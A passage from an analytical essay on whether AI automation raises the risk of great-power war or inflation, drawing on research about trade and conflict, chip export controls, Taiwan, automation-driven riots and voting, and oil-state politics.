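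The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operators. It could slow adoption in countries that aren't rivals of the United States. If it works as intended, it will also make the American lead in AI larger and longer. According to the preventive-war argument, a more one-sided shift in power makes war more likely.

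### Why a lead in models may not become a lead in factories

China has a larger industrial base than the United States for building the robots, motors, batteries and power plants that automation requires. Its manufacturing output in 2023 was roughly 1.6 times America's by value, and it generates more than twice as much electricity.

In Binder's model, if the American and Chinese economies both doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of about eight months to match a Chinese manufacturing sector 1.6 times as large as its own. If the first doubling took four years, the head start would have to be nearly three years. An American lead of some months in AI models wouldn't be enough at that stage, unless China lacked the chips to run its robots.

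In 2023 Ding argued that China ranked much lower on adopting new technologies across its economy than on inventing them, and that observers who looked only at its research had overestimated its power. Chinese factories have bought robots quickly, but a country with excellent car plants can still have small firms that hardly use software. The chip controls affect the use of AI as well as its development, because AI needs chips every time it runs.

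Given these opposite advantages, the shift will most likely be uneven, with neither country leading in everything. That is less alarming for relations between the two than for countries with neither good models nor many factories, which could fall behind them both.

### How to tell which view is right

The fast and slow views lead to different expectations for the next few years.

| What to watch | If automation is spreading fast | If it is spreading slowly |
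|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robots | Production reaches tens of millions within a few years | Most remain in trials or do a few simple jobs |
| Electricity generation | Grows by about 19 percent a year, enough to double in four years | Grows by a few percent a year |
| Factory employment | May rise at first as firms build robots | Follows the usual business cycle |
| Open-ended research by AI agents | Expert reviewers start accepting the papers | Reviewers still reject most of them |
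| Drug trials and building permits | Take much less time | Take about as long as now, with more projects waiting |

Some obvious signs of spreading automation are unreliable. Higher prices for machinery and construction work would fit Binder's forecast, but data centres are already raising those prices without automating the rest of the economy. Rising unemployment could come from an ordinary recession. Scores on AI tests are also becoming less useful, because the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

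The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask whether evidence will arrive in time for them to change course. Electricity and robot production are hard to fake, but a government that waited for them to surge would lose several years. Tests of AI on open-ended research would give an earlier warning but wouldn't show whether factories were changing. Orders for machine tools, transformers and robot parts come between these two signals in time, because companies often place them a year or more before a new plant opens. Foreign governments can also track many of these orders through trade statistics and company accounts, but they can't track research inside an AI company that way.

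## Whether automation weakens the trade ties that restrain rivals

A government that sees its rival pulling ahead may still hesitate to attack if that rival buys its exports and supplies its factories. Automation would weaken this restraint if trade makes war less likely and automation reduces trade between rivals. The evidence that trade makes war less likely is fairly good, although trade may matter little between nuclear powers. It is much less certain that automation would reduce trade between rivals, because an automated economy may need fewer foreign workers but more foreign chips and minerals.

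### Evidence that trade prevents conflict

Countries that trade a lot tend to be friendly already, so comparing them with countries that trade little can't show that trade keeps the peace. Fan, Wo and Xiang (2025), in *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, used 833,485 political events from 1950 to 2024 to measure how closely governments were aligned, and found that trade follows alignment. Geography also complicates the comparison, since neighbours trade more and are more likely to have borders to fight over.

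*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this problem with data on trade and conflict from 1962 to 2014. As air freight became cheaper, some pairs of countries benefited much more than others. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels about 14,000 kilometres, but a plane flies less than 3,000. The sea route between Germany and Norway was already short, so planes changed little. Politics didn't determine which pairs had long sea routes, so if conflict fell most where planes shortened the journey most, trade is a likely cause.

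*How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and written by Philip Luck and Christopher Meissner, reports that doubling the trade between two countries reduces their probability of military conflict by roughly 30 percent. That would lower a 1 percent yearly risk to 0.7 percent. If the relationship also holds in reverse, halving trade would raise a 1 percent risk to about 1.4 percent. More trade also makes governments less likely to see each other as enemies. The researchers got a similar result from the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

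Planes carry students, tourists and diplomats as well as goods. If these visits reduce hostility, the estimated effect of trade includes some of their effect. Feng and colleagues report that the result holds up under many checks for other causes, but it is an average over many pairs of countries, and most military conflicts are far smaller than a war between great powers.

Trade reduced the risk most in East and Southeast Asia, including for China and South Korea. *Mutually Assured Disruption* (2024) counts economic interdependence as a major reason East Asia has had no war between states since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. American alliances and nuclear weapons probably helped too.

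### How trade can strengthen a challenger

Trade between the United States and China grew more than 100-fold from 1980 to 2010, yet the two countries later became more hostile. Zeng (2024), in *Microchips and sneakers*, attributes this partly to trade's effect on military power. A country at war loses trade for a few years, but it may keep conquered territory for much longer. A weaker state may accept the temporary loss if trade has made it rich and technically advanced enough to win. Zeng finds that more trade in strategic goods, such as microchips rather than sneakers, promotes peace when the weaker state is bad at turning its gains into military power, but that this benefit can disappear as the state gets better at doing so.

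Smaller economies also tend to gain more from trade relative to their size. *Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025), a survey of economic models, describes how a small country may spend more of these gains on weapons than its larger partner does. The larger country is still the richer and stronger of the two, but its relative power may fall by enough to outweigh its gains from trade.

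Automation probably gives governments more reason to restrict trade with rivals. The chips and robots that raise a rival's civilian output can also help produce weapons, so a government may restrict the trade that automation makes most valuable.

### How much lost trade adds to the cost of war

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) combines models of world trade and diplomacy to study what happens if the United States reduces its trade with China. As in Fearon's account of war, each government has private information about how much a war would hurt it. Each announces a cost, and the one that announces the higher cost makes a concession to the other. If they understate their costs by too much, negotiations fail and war begins.

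If C_A and C_B are the percentages of consumption that the two countries would lose in a war, the probability of a peaceful settlement is

[(C_A + C_B)/η]²

up to a maximum of 1, where η measures how uncertain the governments are about each other's costs. The concession that A should expect to make is (C_A − C_B)/2. Trade therefore helps to keep the peace by raising the combined cost of war, but a country that depends on trade more than its rival does has to concede more.

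In the mid-1990s, China was making concessions worth about 0.2 percent of American consumption. By 2015 these had effectively disappeared, because the United States had come to depend more on Chinese goods.

The model then raises the cost of shipping Chinese goods to the United States by 25 percent, as a large tariff would. American imports from China fall by about two-thirds, and the chance of settling a dispute peacefully falls from 100 to about 97 percent. Cutting imports reduces the economic damage a war would do to the United States but makes war more likely, which is the paradox in the title. When Mayer and colleagues account for this risk, the best increase in trade costs for the United States is 8 percent, compared with 13 percent if war is impossible. Larger cuts in trade make sense only if war is already quite likely, because a country that expects to fight benefits from having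 less to lose.

Lost trade is a small part of the estimated loss from war in these calculations. The estimated American loss peaked at 14.4 percent of consumption in 2014, with only about 1.3 points coming from lost trade. Most of the rest comes from an assumption that war would reduce output by 13 percent. If automation removed 1.3 points from each side's losses, the chance of a peaceful settlement under the formula would be about 83 percent.

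That figure probably exaggerates the danger. Mayer and colleagues don't know the value of η, so they choose one that makes peace only just certain in 2018. Any fall in the cost of war then creates some risk. If the combined cost had been 5 percent above the minimum needed to guarantee peace, the 25 percent rise in trade costs would have created no risk. The model also assumes a conventional war. A nuclear war would do so much damage that losing trade as well would hardly change the calculation.

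Lost trade has been a larger part of the cost in long wars. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) reports estimates by the economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor that the Second World War permanently cost the countries that fought it an average of 6.6 percent of GDP, and that lost trade cost them another 2.5 percent. In their data from 1870 to 1997, war reduced trade between enemies by 85 percent and trade with neutral countries by 12 percent, and trade took about ten years to recover.

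Enemies don't always stop trading, though. The MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* notes that opposing sides continued some trade in most great-power wars since 1854. During the Crimean War, Russia kept selling Britain raw materials that British industry needed. A government that expects to keep its most important imports during a war has less reason to avoid one.

### Copeland's argument and Japan in 1941

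The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that governments care more about the trade they expect in future than about the trade they have now. He illustrates this in a reply to critics of his book *Economic Interdependence and War*, in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). Suppose a country's output is 100 without trade and 110 with it. If its partner cuts off trade after the country has specialised, output falls to 85, because the country no longer makes many things it needs. It therefore stands to lose 25, which is more than the 10 it gained from trade.

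As long as the country expects trade to continue, those 25 units give it a reason to keep the peace. If it expects to lose the trade whatever it does, it can't preserve those units by staying at peace, and its leaders may consider taking by force what they can no longer buy.

Copeland's best-known example is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. In July, Japanese troops occupied southern French Indochina, from which they could threaten the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States responded with an embargo that, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), deprived Japan of 80 percent of the oil it required. To get the oil back, Japan would have had to withdraw from both Indochina and China. It tried several rounds of diplomacy, but moved decisively towards war in late November, when President Roosevelt still wouldn't relax the sanctions. The attack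 on Pearl Harbor in December was meant to protect the conquest of Southeast Asia and its oil.

American industry was about ten times as large as Japan's, and Admiral Yamamoto, Japan's fleet commander, had warned two months earlier against starting a war with so little chance of success. But Japanese leaders believed their chances would only get worse. Copeland says they knew that Japan might eventually recover from losing the oil, but that the United States and the Soviet Union would have grown much stronger by then. The embargo therefore created the kind of power shift that leads to preventive war.

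Historians disagree about how much the embargo was to blame. Record regards Japanese aggression as the root cause and gives national pride as much weight as oil. Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, rejects the claim that Roosevelt deliberately provoked the attack to enter the war in Europe, but Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was purposeful and part of an American strategy that began soon after the First World War. Whoever is right, Japan lost its trade because it was already conquering its neighbours, so the case is better evidence that an embargo can widen a war than that lost trade can start one between countries at peace.

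Benjamin Fordham, a critic in the roundtable, points out that assassinations had helped put uncompromising men in charge of Japan. Other leaders might have accepted the American terms. He also objects that Copeland studies only crises, wars and the years leading up to them. This leaves out rivals that traded and stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896, so it may understate how often trade prevents war.

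Fordham does accept that expected trade is what should matter. Automation could therefore harm relations long before it reduces trade. If American firms announced that robots would soon make everything they now buy from China, Chinese leaders would have less reason to protect that trade, even if its volume had not yet fallen.

But the Japanese example fits scarce inputs, such as chips and minerals, much better than exports of clothes or toys. Japan could hope to replace American oil by capturing oil fields, whereas a country whose customers have bought robots can't win them back by conquering anyone. It would have less to lose from a war but nothing obvious to gain.

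### Whether machines would bring production home

Suppose a kitchen appliance takes four hours of work, and its materials and machines cost 60 dollars anywhere. With wages of 25 dollars an hour at home and 5 dollars abroad, it costs 160 dollars to make at home and 80 abroad. Shipping adds 15 dollars, so importing it costs 95, much less than making it at home. If robots then do the work for 2 dollars an hour in both countries, the appliance costs 68 dollars to make at home and 83 to import, and production moves home.

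Automation removes only the trade that depends on wage differences, so the result changes if something other than labour is cheaper abroad. If the foreign country's cheap electricity and nearby suppliers save 20 dollars per appliance, the imported appliance costs 63 dollars and production stays abroad.

So far, robots seem to have increased imports from poorer countries more often than they have reduced them. In a World Bank study of the years 1995 to 2015, Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that when an industry in a rich country used more robots, it imported more from poorer countries and increased its exports to them by even more. Robots made the industry more productive, so it grew and bought more foreign parts. Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb found that robots led some Spanish manufacturers to start importing from lower-income countries, while firms that already imported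 from those countries hardly changed the amount they bought.

Marius Faber, however, found that American robots reduced Mexican exports and eliminated jobs in the parts of Mexico most exposed to the competition. All these studies are also limited to robots that did a few tasks, such as welding, in factories that still needed many people and many parts made by hand. A robot that could make the parts too would give a firm less reason to import them.

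In simulations for its *World Trade Report 2025*, the World Trade Organization (WTO) predicted that by 2040 AI would raise world trade by 34 to 37 percent and world output by 12 to 13 percent, compared with a future without AI. The ratio of trade to output would therefore be about a fifth higher than it would be without AI. The largest increase was in services that firms can deliver over the internet, because AI makes them cheaper to produce and helps with translation, paperwork and finding customers.

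These simulations model an economy in which AI helps people work and trade, so we can learn little from them about automated production. They also don't show whether rivals would trade more with each other. American AI companies don't offer their chatbots in China, and China blocks many foreign online services, so much of the growth in AI services may happen between friendly countries.

Building AI has so far required a lot of trade. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, names AI investment as one reason world trade grew in 2025, after the WTO forecast a decline that April. A single AI chip may depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, Korean memory and a Taiwanese factory. Even with robots, it wouldn't make sense for every country to copy this supply chain, because a leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and must sell worldwide to recover that money.

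Robots also need minerals, some of which come from a rival. Many electric motors contain rare-earth magnets, and the economist Isabelle Méjean explains in VoxTalks Economics' *The Safety Paradox* that China has a near monopoly on mining and refining rare earths and on making the magnets. An American factory that replaced Chinese workers with robots could therefore still depend on China for the robots' motors. In a crisis, this might be more dangerous than dependence on Chinese workers, because a government can stop a few shipments of magnets much more easily than it can give up millions of factory jobs.

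The risk of war between two rivals may depend more on whom they trade with than on how much they trade in total. Thoenig finds that trade between rivals tends to make war between them less likely, while more trade with other countries makes it more likely, for plausible values in the model. If China bought Brazilian grain instead of American grain, it would lose less in a war with the United States. Automation could cause the same shift if rivals stopped buying each other's manufactured goods and bought more minerals from third countries.

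Automation could also make the rivals' economies more alike. Part of the trade between the United States and China happens because Chinese labour is cheaper. If both had cheap robots, they might sell similar machines and AI services to the same foreign customers. Garfinkel and Syropoulos explain that this is bad for peace because a country that weakens a competing exporter gets better prices for its own goods, which gives it another reason to arm. They also cite evidence that countries spend more on their armed forces when trading with rivals is costly, and less when trading with friends is costly.

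### Taiwan and the dependence that AI creates

Taiwan is the clearest case of AI making rivals depend on a place that one of them might attack. China claims the island, and the United States sells it weapons without promising to defend it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design.

A war would stop new chips from arriving, but chips already in robots and data centres would still work. Suppose a country doubles its stock of AI chips every year and gets nine-tenths of the new ones from Taiwan. If it loses that supply, after two years it would have about 1.2 times its original stock instead of four times, and so would miss most of the growth it expected.

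Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about 10 trillion dollars, or a tenth of its output, in the first year. Taiwan would lose 40 percent of its GDP, China almost 17 percent and the United States almost 7. China's loss is so large mainly because it would lose much of its trade with rich countries, not just its access to chips. If automation reduced Chinese exports to those countries, China would have less trade to lose and so less reason to avoid a war, even if everyone still needed Taiwan's chip factories.

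In *When Trade Leads to War*, Copeland (August 2022) compared China's need for Taiwanese chips with Japan's need for oil. He said that China relied on Taiwan for more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips and might decide to take the island at once if it suspected the United States of planning to cut off the supply. He quoted a prominent Chinese economist who had said that China should seize the chip factories if it faced sanctions like those on Russia. Copeland advised assuring China that it would keep receiving the chips.

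American export controls have since done much of what he warned against, and China hasn't invaded. This counts somewhat against his argument, but the cut-off was less complete than the oil embargo. China could still buy older chips, make some of its own and rent computing power abroad. An invasion also couldn't have secured the chips the way Japan hoped to secure oil. Fighting might destroy the factories, and even undamaged ones would need foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals. Brooks thought this kind of dispersed production made conquest unprofitable.

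The controls may also make China more willing to see the factories stop, which may be more dangerous than tempting it to capture them. If China already gets few of the best chips, it loses less from a stoppage, while the United States loses the main source of its AI hardware. A Chinese government that feared falling far behind might see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow the United States down, though it would still have to accept enormous losses in its other trade and a serious risk of war with a nuclear power.

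New factories outside Taiwan would make a blockade of the island less tempting, because it would do less damage to American AI. TSMC has announced plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group projected in 2024 that Taiwan's share of the capacity to make the most advanced processors would fall from 69 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in 2032, while the American share would rise from almost nothing to 28 percent.

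Many Taiwanese worry that these factories will also make the United States less willing to defend them. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, lower American losses reduce the combined losses from war, which makes a peaceful settlement less likely. The change should be gradual, since Taiwan would still have almost half of the capacity in 2032, and TSMC develops its newest manufacturing processes there first. The United States also has reasons to defend Taiwan that are unrelated to chips, such as its alliances with Japan and the Philippines. For some years, then, new factories will probably reduce China's incentive to attack the supply of chips more than they reduce America's interest in protecting Taiwan.

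### Which trade data would settle the matter

Automation and tariffs could both reduce trade between the United States and China. Comparing American imports from China with those from friendlier low-wage countries, such as Vietnam and Bangladesh, would help show which is responsible. If robots are bringing production home, imports should fall from all of these countries, and fall most in the industries that install the most robots. If politics is the cause, American firms should buy less from China and more from the others.

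Ordinary customs figures can mislead here, since a Vietnamese laptop may contain many Chinese parts. Economists can correct for this with data on where each part of a product's value was added, but those data arrive late. The data that Mayer and colleagues used in November 2025 ended in 2020.

The time each rival would need to replace what it buys from the other is a better guide to how much trade still restrains them than the value of that trade. Replacing 10 billion dollars' worth of toys might take months, while replacing a much smaller value of magnets might take years. Stockpiling is harder to interpret, because a government may only fear an embargo, but it will also be better able to fight once the stockpile is full.

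None of these figures would predict when a war will start. Thoenig (2023) warned in a presentation that trade levels change too slowly for that, though they may help to show which pairs of countries are more likely to fight. Copeland's theory suggests watching for sudden changes in what governments expect, such as those caused by a new export ban or the collapse of trade talks. These changes don't appear in trade statistics until later, so researchers would have to look for them in official documents and in the long-term supply contracts that firms sign or cancel.

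## Whether displaced workers push governments toward war or inflation

Automation could also affect the risk of war and inflation through domestic politics. One argument is that people who lose their jobs will riot or vote for nationalists, and that frightened leaders will respond by starting a foreign conflict or printing money. The opposite argument is that displaced workers will have almost no influence, because rulers who no longer need workers, soldiers or taxpayers can ignore the people who would otherwise restrain them.

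### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

In August 1830, farm workers in Kent began setting fires and smashing threshing machines. By 1832, more than 3,000 riots had followed across 45 counties. Hand threshing, which separates grain from chaff, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let one worker thresh about five times as much.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate threshing machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a machine and 13.6 percent of those without. That alone doesn't prove that machines caused riots, since farmers may have avoided buying them where workers were already angry. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil, because only wheat was worth threshing by machine and English farmers grew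 less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, although they had been no calmer than other parishes before 1830.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the advertisements used to count threshing machines missed most of them. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had an advertisement mentioning one. Taken literally, the soil-based estimate implies that each extra machine caused more than six riots. If the advertisements caught about one machine in nine, the figure falls to about 0.7, which is still a lot when the average parish had 0.3 riots.

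Workers rioted less when they could leave for work elsewhere. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. Machines that took factory, farm and office jobs at the same time could therefore cause more unrest, because displaced workers would have few other jobs to move to. Winter unemployment was only about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread, so job losses that look small on average can accompany serious unrest if they are sudden and local. However, the harvest had also been poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had encouraged the rioters.

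The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. In 1832 Parliament extended the vote, partly out of fear of more unrest. Britain didn't start a foreign war to distract the rioters, and the pound stayed convertible into gold.

### Robots and nationalist votes

Workers who lose out to machines today are more likely to change their vote than to riot. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied 83 elections in 14 West European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. They estimated each region's exposure to robots from the industries it had before robots became common. To rule out local causes, they predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in the same industries in other countries. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a typical difference between regions, raised the radical-right vote share by 1.8 percentage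 points, compared with an average share of 5.7 percent. Left-wing parties, which might have offered displaced workers more generous benefits, gained nothing.

A person's current job is a poor measure of exposure to robots, because someone who would once have built cars may now clean a restaurant. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig therefore predicted what job each person would probably have had before the robots arrived (*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, 2021). According to a summary from Bocconi University, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, by 3.5 percentage points, when average support was around 5 percent. The difference remained after accounting for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and other common explanations.

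Both studies compare people or places with more and less exposure. They can't show how much robots raised the radical right's total vote, because automation may also have changed how less exposed people voted.

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found that across 3,108 US counties, Donald Trump improved most on the previous Republican result where exposure to robots had grown fastest. They calculated that if that growth had been 95 percent lower, Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 election because Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for her, Pennsylvania by only 0.01 points. The calculation uses an estimate of the robots' effect based on where industries were located in 1980, which is more than twice as large as the estimate from a direct comparison of counties. With the smaller estimate, only Michigan changes sides and Trump still wins. It is therefore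 fairly likely that robots helped Trump, but quite uncertain that they decided the election.

Nationalist voters don't necessarily want war. Germany's AfD opposes sending weapons to Ukraine, and Trump campaigned in 2016 against wars like the one in Iraq. Tariffs are a more direct consequence. Anelli and colleagues cite evidence that people favour protection from foreign trade after job losses, even when technology caused the losses. Workers replaced by robots may therefore demand less trade with China, which would weaken one of the economic restraints on war.

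### Whether leaders start wars to distract people

According to the diversionary theory of war, leaders fight abroad to distract people from trouble at home. The standard example is Argentina, where unions led large protests against the military government in March 1982, with inflation above 100 percent a year. Three days later, Argentine troops invaded the Falkland Islands, and crowds came out to cheer. But the generals had begun planning the invasion months before those protests, and their leader lost power within days of Argentina's defeat in June.

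Statistical studies don't show that domestic trouble generally leads governments to start conflicts. Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis examined 18 industrialised democracies from 1952 to 1988 and found no consistent link between domestic trouble and starting disputes. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders in greater danger of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. One explanation is that a defeat is most dangerous for an insecure leader. Another is that foreign governments avoid provoking a leader who might welcome a fight, so the leader has fewer opportunities to start one.

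The evidence on China, the country that matters most for a great-power war, is reassuring. The political scientist Taylor Fravel studied China's 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and found that it had offered compromises in 17 of them, often when its rulers faced unrest at home. They wanted their neighbours' help, or at least quiet borders, while they dealt with the unrest. This pattern may not extend to Taiwan, where a concession could itself threaten the government's legitimacy. However, Sara Mitchell and Brandon Prins found that high inflation was more likely to lead to the use of force between long-standing rivals than between other states, and China and the United States are rivals.

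Even a successful war doesn't replace lost jobs. About 89 percent of Americans approved of President George H. W. Bush after the Gulf War in early 1991, but he lost the election the next year, when unemployment was above 7 percent. A war would give a leader facing permanent job losses at most a few months of political relief, and fighting a nuclear-armed rival would be extremely dangerous.

Job losses can still help bring a warlike leader to power. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* treats Germany as the most alarming precedent. Unemployment there was just over 30 percent in the year Hitler took office. He had wanted to conquer territory in the east long before the Depression, which helped give him the power to do it. By the time he invaded Poland in 1939, Germany was short of workers, so he wasn't trying to distract the unemployed.

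For a leader, printing money is less dangerous than war and probably more tempting, because it can pay for benefits without a new tax. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied 51 populist presidents and prime ministers from 1900 to 2020. They found that income per person was about 10 percent lower after 15 years than it would otherwise have been, and that economic stability usually declined. Turkey's central bank cut interest rates in late 2021 under pressure from President Erdoğan, although inflation was already high. Annual inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022. Savers lost a great deal, but prices rose far more slowly than in a hyperinflation. Displaced workers are thus more likely to push a government into high inflation than into complete currency collapse, unless the government also can no longer tax the owners of the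 machines.

### Wages, loot and civil war

A different danger in poor countries with weak governments is that people who can't earn a living will join an armed group. Economists call this the opportunity-cost theory of civil conflict, because a fighter gives up the wage he could have earned.

Low wages often come with little to steal, so it isn't obvious that poverty leads to violence. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, deal with this by modelling wages and loot together. People in their model can either work or steal from those who do, and they switch until both choices pay the same. Let a be the fraction of people who steal and S the fraction of national income they take. With wage w, L people, and capital K earning a return r, the balance is

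S/a = wL/(rK + wL)

When few people steal, the right-hand side nearly equals the labour share. A lower labour share therefore means each thief takes less relative to an equal share of the economy, which happens only when more thieves compete for the loot.

Suppose thieves take the easiest targets first, so that the share of national income stolen, S, is 0.06 times the square root of the share of people who steal, a. When the labour share is 60 percent, 1 percent of people steal, and they take 0.6 percent of national income. If the labour share falls to 30 percent, 4 percent of people steal, and they take 1.2 percent. Theft can increase in this way even if wages rise. In the earlier example, automation tripled output and halved the labour share, so workers' total pay rose by half, but there was three times as much to steal.

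The result depends on the assumption that theft or fighting uses more labour, relative to capital, than the rest of the economy does. That assumption is realistic for rebels with rifles, but it would no longer hold if owners could protect their property with cheap guard robots, or if armed groups began to rely on machines instead of recruits.

The theory also implies that a universal basic income wouldn't reduce theft, because people would receive it whether they worked or stole. Subsidising wages with a tax on capital does reduce theft in the model. But the model leaves out anger, hunger and the wish to be treated fairly, so a basic income might do more for peace than the model predicts.

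Colombia's civil war provides a good test. Dube and Vargas (2008), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, followed about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Producing coffee takes many more workers than producing oil. World markets largely set the prices of both, so local fighting is unlikely to explain changes in those prices.

| | Coffee | Oil |
|---|---|---|
| Change in world price | Fell 68 percent, 1997 to 2003 | Rose 137 percent, 1998 to 2005 |
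| Local economic effect | Lower wages | More revenue for local governments |
| Extra violence | 4 percent more guerrilla attacks, 7 percent more paramilitary attacks | 13 percent more paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing area, 27 percent more in the average pipeline area |

The increases are relative to places that didn't produce the commodity and come from a 2008 draft of the study. Lower wages made it cheaper for armed groups to recruit in coffee areas, and there was more to steal in oil areas. Thieves drilled so many holes in Colombia's main pipeline that people called it "the flute", and the mayors of six oil towns gave one paramilitary group control of more than half their budgets. Dube and Vargas found the same contrast between other crops, such as sugar and bananas, and other minerals, such as coal and gold.

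If automation reduced wages while raising the income from property, it would combine the coffee shock with the oil shock. A poor country whose export industries lost customers to automated producers abroad would suffer only the coffee shock, since the new wealth would be in other countries. Neither case would necessarily lead to war if there were no armed groups to join. Colombia already had guerrillas and paramilitaries who paid or fed their recruits, whereas an unemployed accountant in Ohio has no such group nearby and would probably be a poor fighter. The theory is therefore more relevant to countries with active insurgencies than to those likely to automate first. Wars in countries with insurgencies could still draw in great powers on opposite sides.

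### The comparison with oil states

Most governments need their people. They fund schools, roads and courts partly because educated workers pay more tax, and they hesitate to start wars partly because voters and soldiers bear the losses. A government funded by oil needs far fewer people, so its ruler can neglect the rest. Some writers use the term "intelligence curse" for the possibility that AI will put every advanced economy in the same position. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, neither they nor the government would earn much from educating people.

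Rich democracies are far from that position. Taxes on work still supply about two-thirds of American federal revenue and, according to Dorrell, 46 percent of British government revenue.

Oil states differ in how well they look after their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute differences like this to rulers' fear of rebellion. Oman's rulers faced a left-wing rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and spent heavily on public services to win people over.

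This explanation makes automated police and soldiers especially important, because they could remove the kind of fear that made Oman's rulers generous. A ruler with obedient machines wouldn't have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed.

Data on oil exporters can help answer whether such a ruler would also start more wars. In *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (2010), the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that states earning at least 10 percent of their GDP from oil exports took part in military disputes about 50 percent more often than other states. Oil states under revolutionary leaders, such as Libya under Gaddafi or Iran after 1979, were much more aggressive than other states, but oil states without such leaders, such as Saudi Arabia, were not.

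Colgan argues that oil has two opposite effects. It gives a leader money and freedom from domestic critics, but also export income that a war could interrupt. For a cautious ruler, these effects roughly cancel out. Revolutions tend to bring ambitious risk-takers to power, and they use the freedom oil gives them. An automated economy would probably work similarly, since its owners would have valuable factories and data centres to lose. The most dangerous sequence would be mass unemployment bringing a revolutionary government to power, then automation freeing that government from needing anyone's support.

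Defenders of today's democracies reply that institutions built before a windfall tend to survive it. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest courts when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remains one. It saves much of its oil revenue in a public fund. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found that natural resources slowed economic growth in countries with weak institutions but not in those with strong ones.

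Norway is only a partial test, however, because oil and gas make up roughly a fifth of its GDP in a typical year, and most Norwegians still have jobs, pay taxes and could bring the country to a halt by striking. Automation would supply a windfall too, but it would also take away workers' power to halt the country. It may already be weakening unions. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025) found that between 2002 and 2018, union membership fell more in West European regions with greater exposure to robots.

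The political power of pensioners is a better reason for optimism. Few pensioners work, and they receive more from the state than they pay in, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. People don't have to be economically useful to have political power as long as elections decide who governs. The protection elections give could last through a transition to automated production if no ruler used the new wealth and police to cancel them. It is much weaker in countries that already lack free elections, including China.

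The oil comparison gives less reason to worry about inflation than about war. A ruler with a large income from machines has little need to print money, and one who can safely ignore the unemployed doesn't have to print it to support them. Inflation would become a danger again if that income suddenly fell.

### Jobs and public opinion in 2026

Americans are uneasy about AI, even though its effects on employment still appeared small in the middle of the year. In a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly.

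So far opponents have mostly used ordinary politics. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states sided against the industry in nearly all of 41 local measures about data centres, according to CNBC's count, reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and pollution. Workers have also won concessions by striking. According to Dorrell, American dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment, though not a complete ban on automation, and Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in scripts after their 2023 strike. Strikes like these work because employers still need the strikers, so workers will have less bargaining power after automation.

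Job losses concentrated in one region or occupation would be a better warning of unrest than polls, since people can dislike a technology for years without rioting. If unemployment rose by two percentage points, roughly the increase that threshing machines caused in winter, about 3.4 million more Americans would be out of work. If those losses were spread across the country and most people soon found other jobs, the result would probably look like a mild recession. If the same number of jobs disappeared permanently from a few cities that depend on office work, conditions would be much closer to those of 1830, although Americans have unemployment insurance and the vote, which most English farm labourers lacked.

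## Whether past shifts in industrial leadership led to war

No country has automated most of its production, so the closest evidence about great powers comes from earlier cases in which one overtook another in industry. Only a handful have occurred since the Industrial Revolution began in the late 18th century. Each involved different alliances, disputes and leaders, so historians can't easily isolate the effect of the industrial shift. The shifts that ended in world wars also happened before nuclear weapons existed, which makes them a limited guide to the risk of war today.

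### The theory of long cycles

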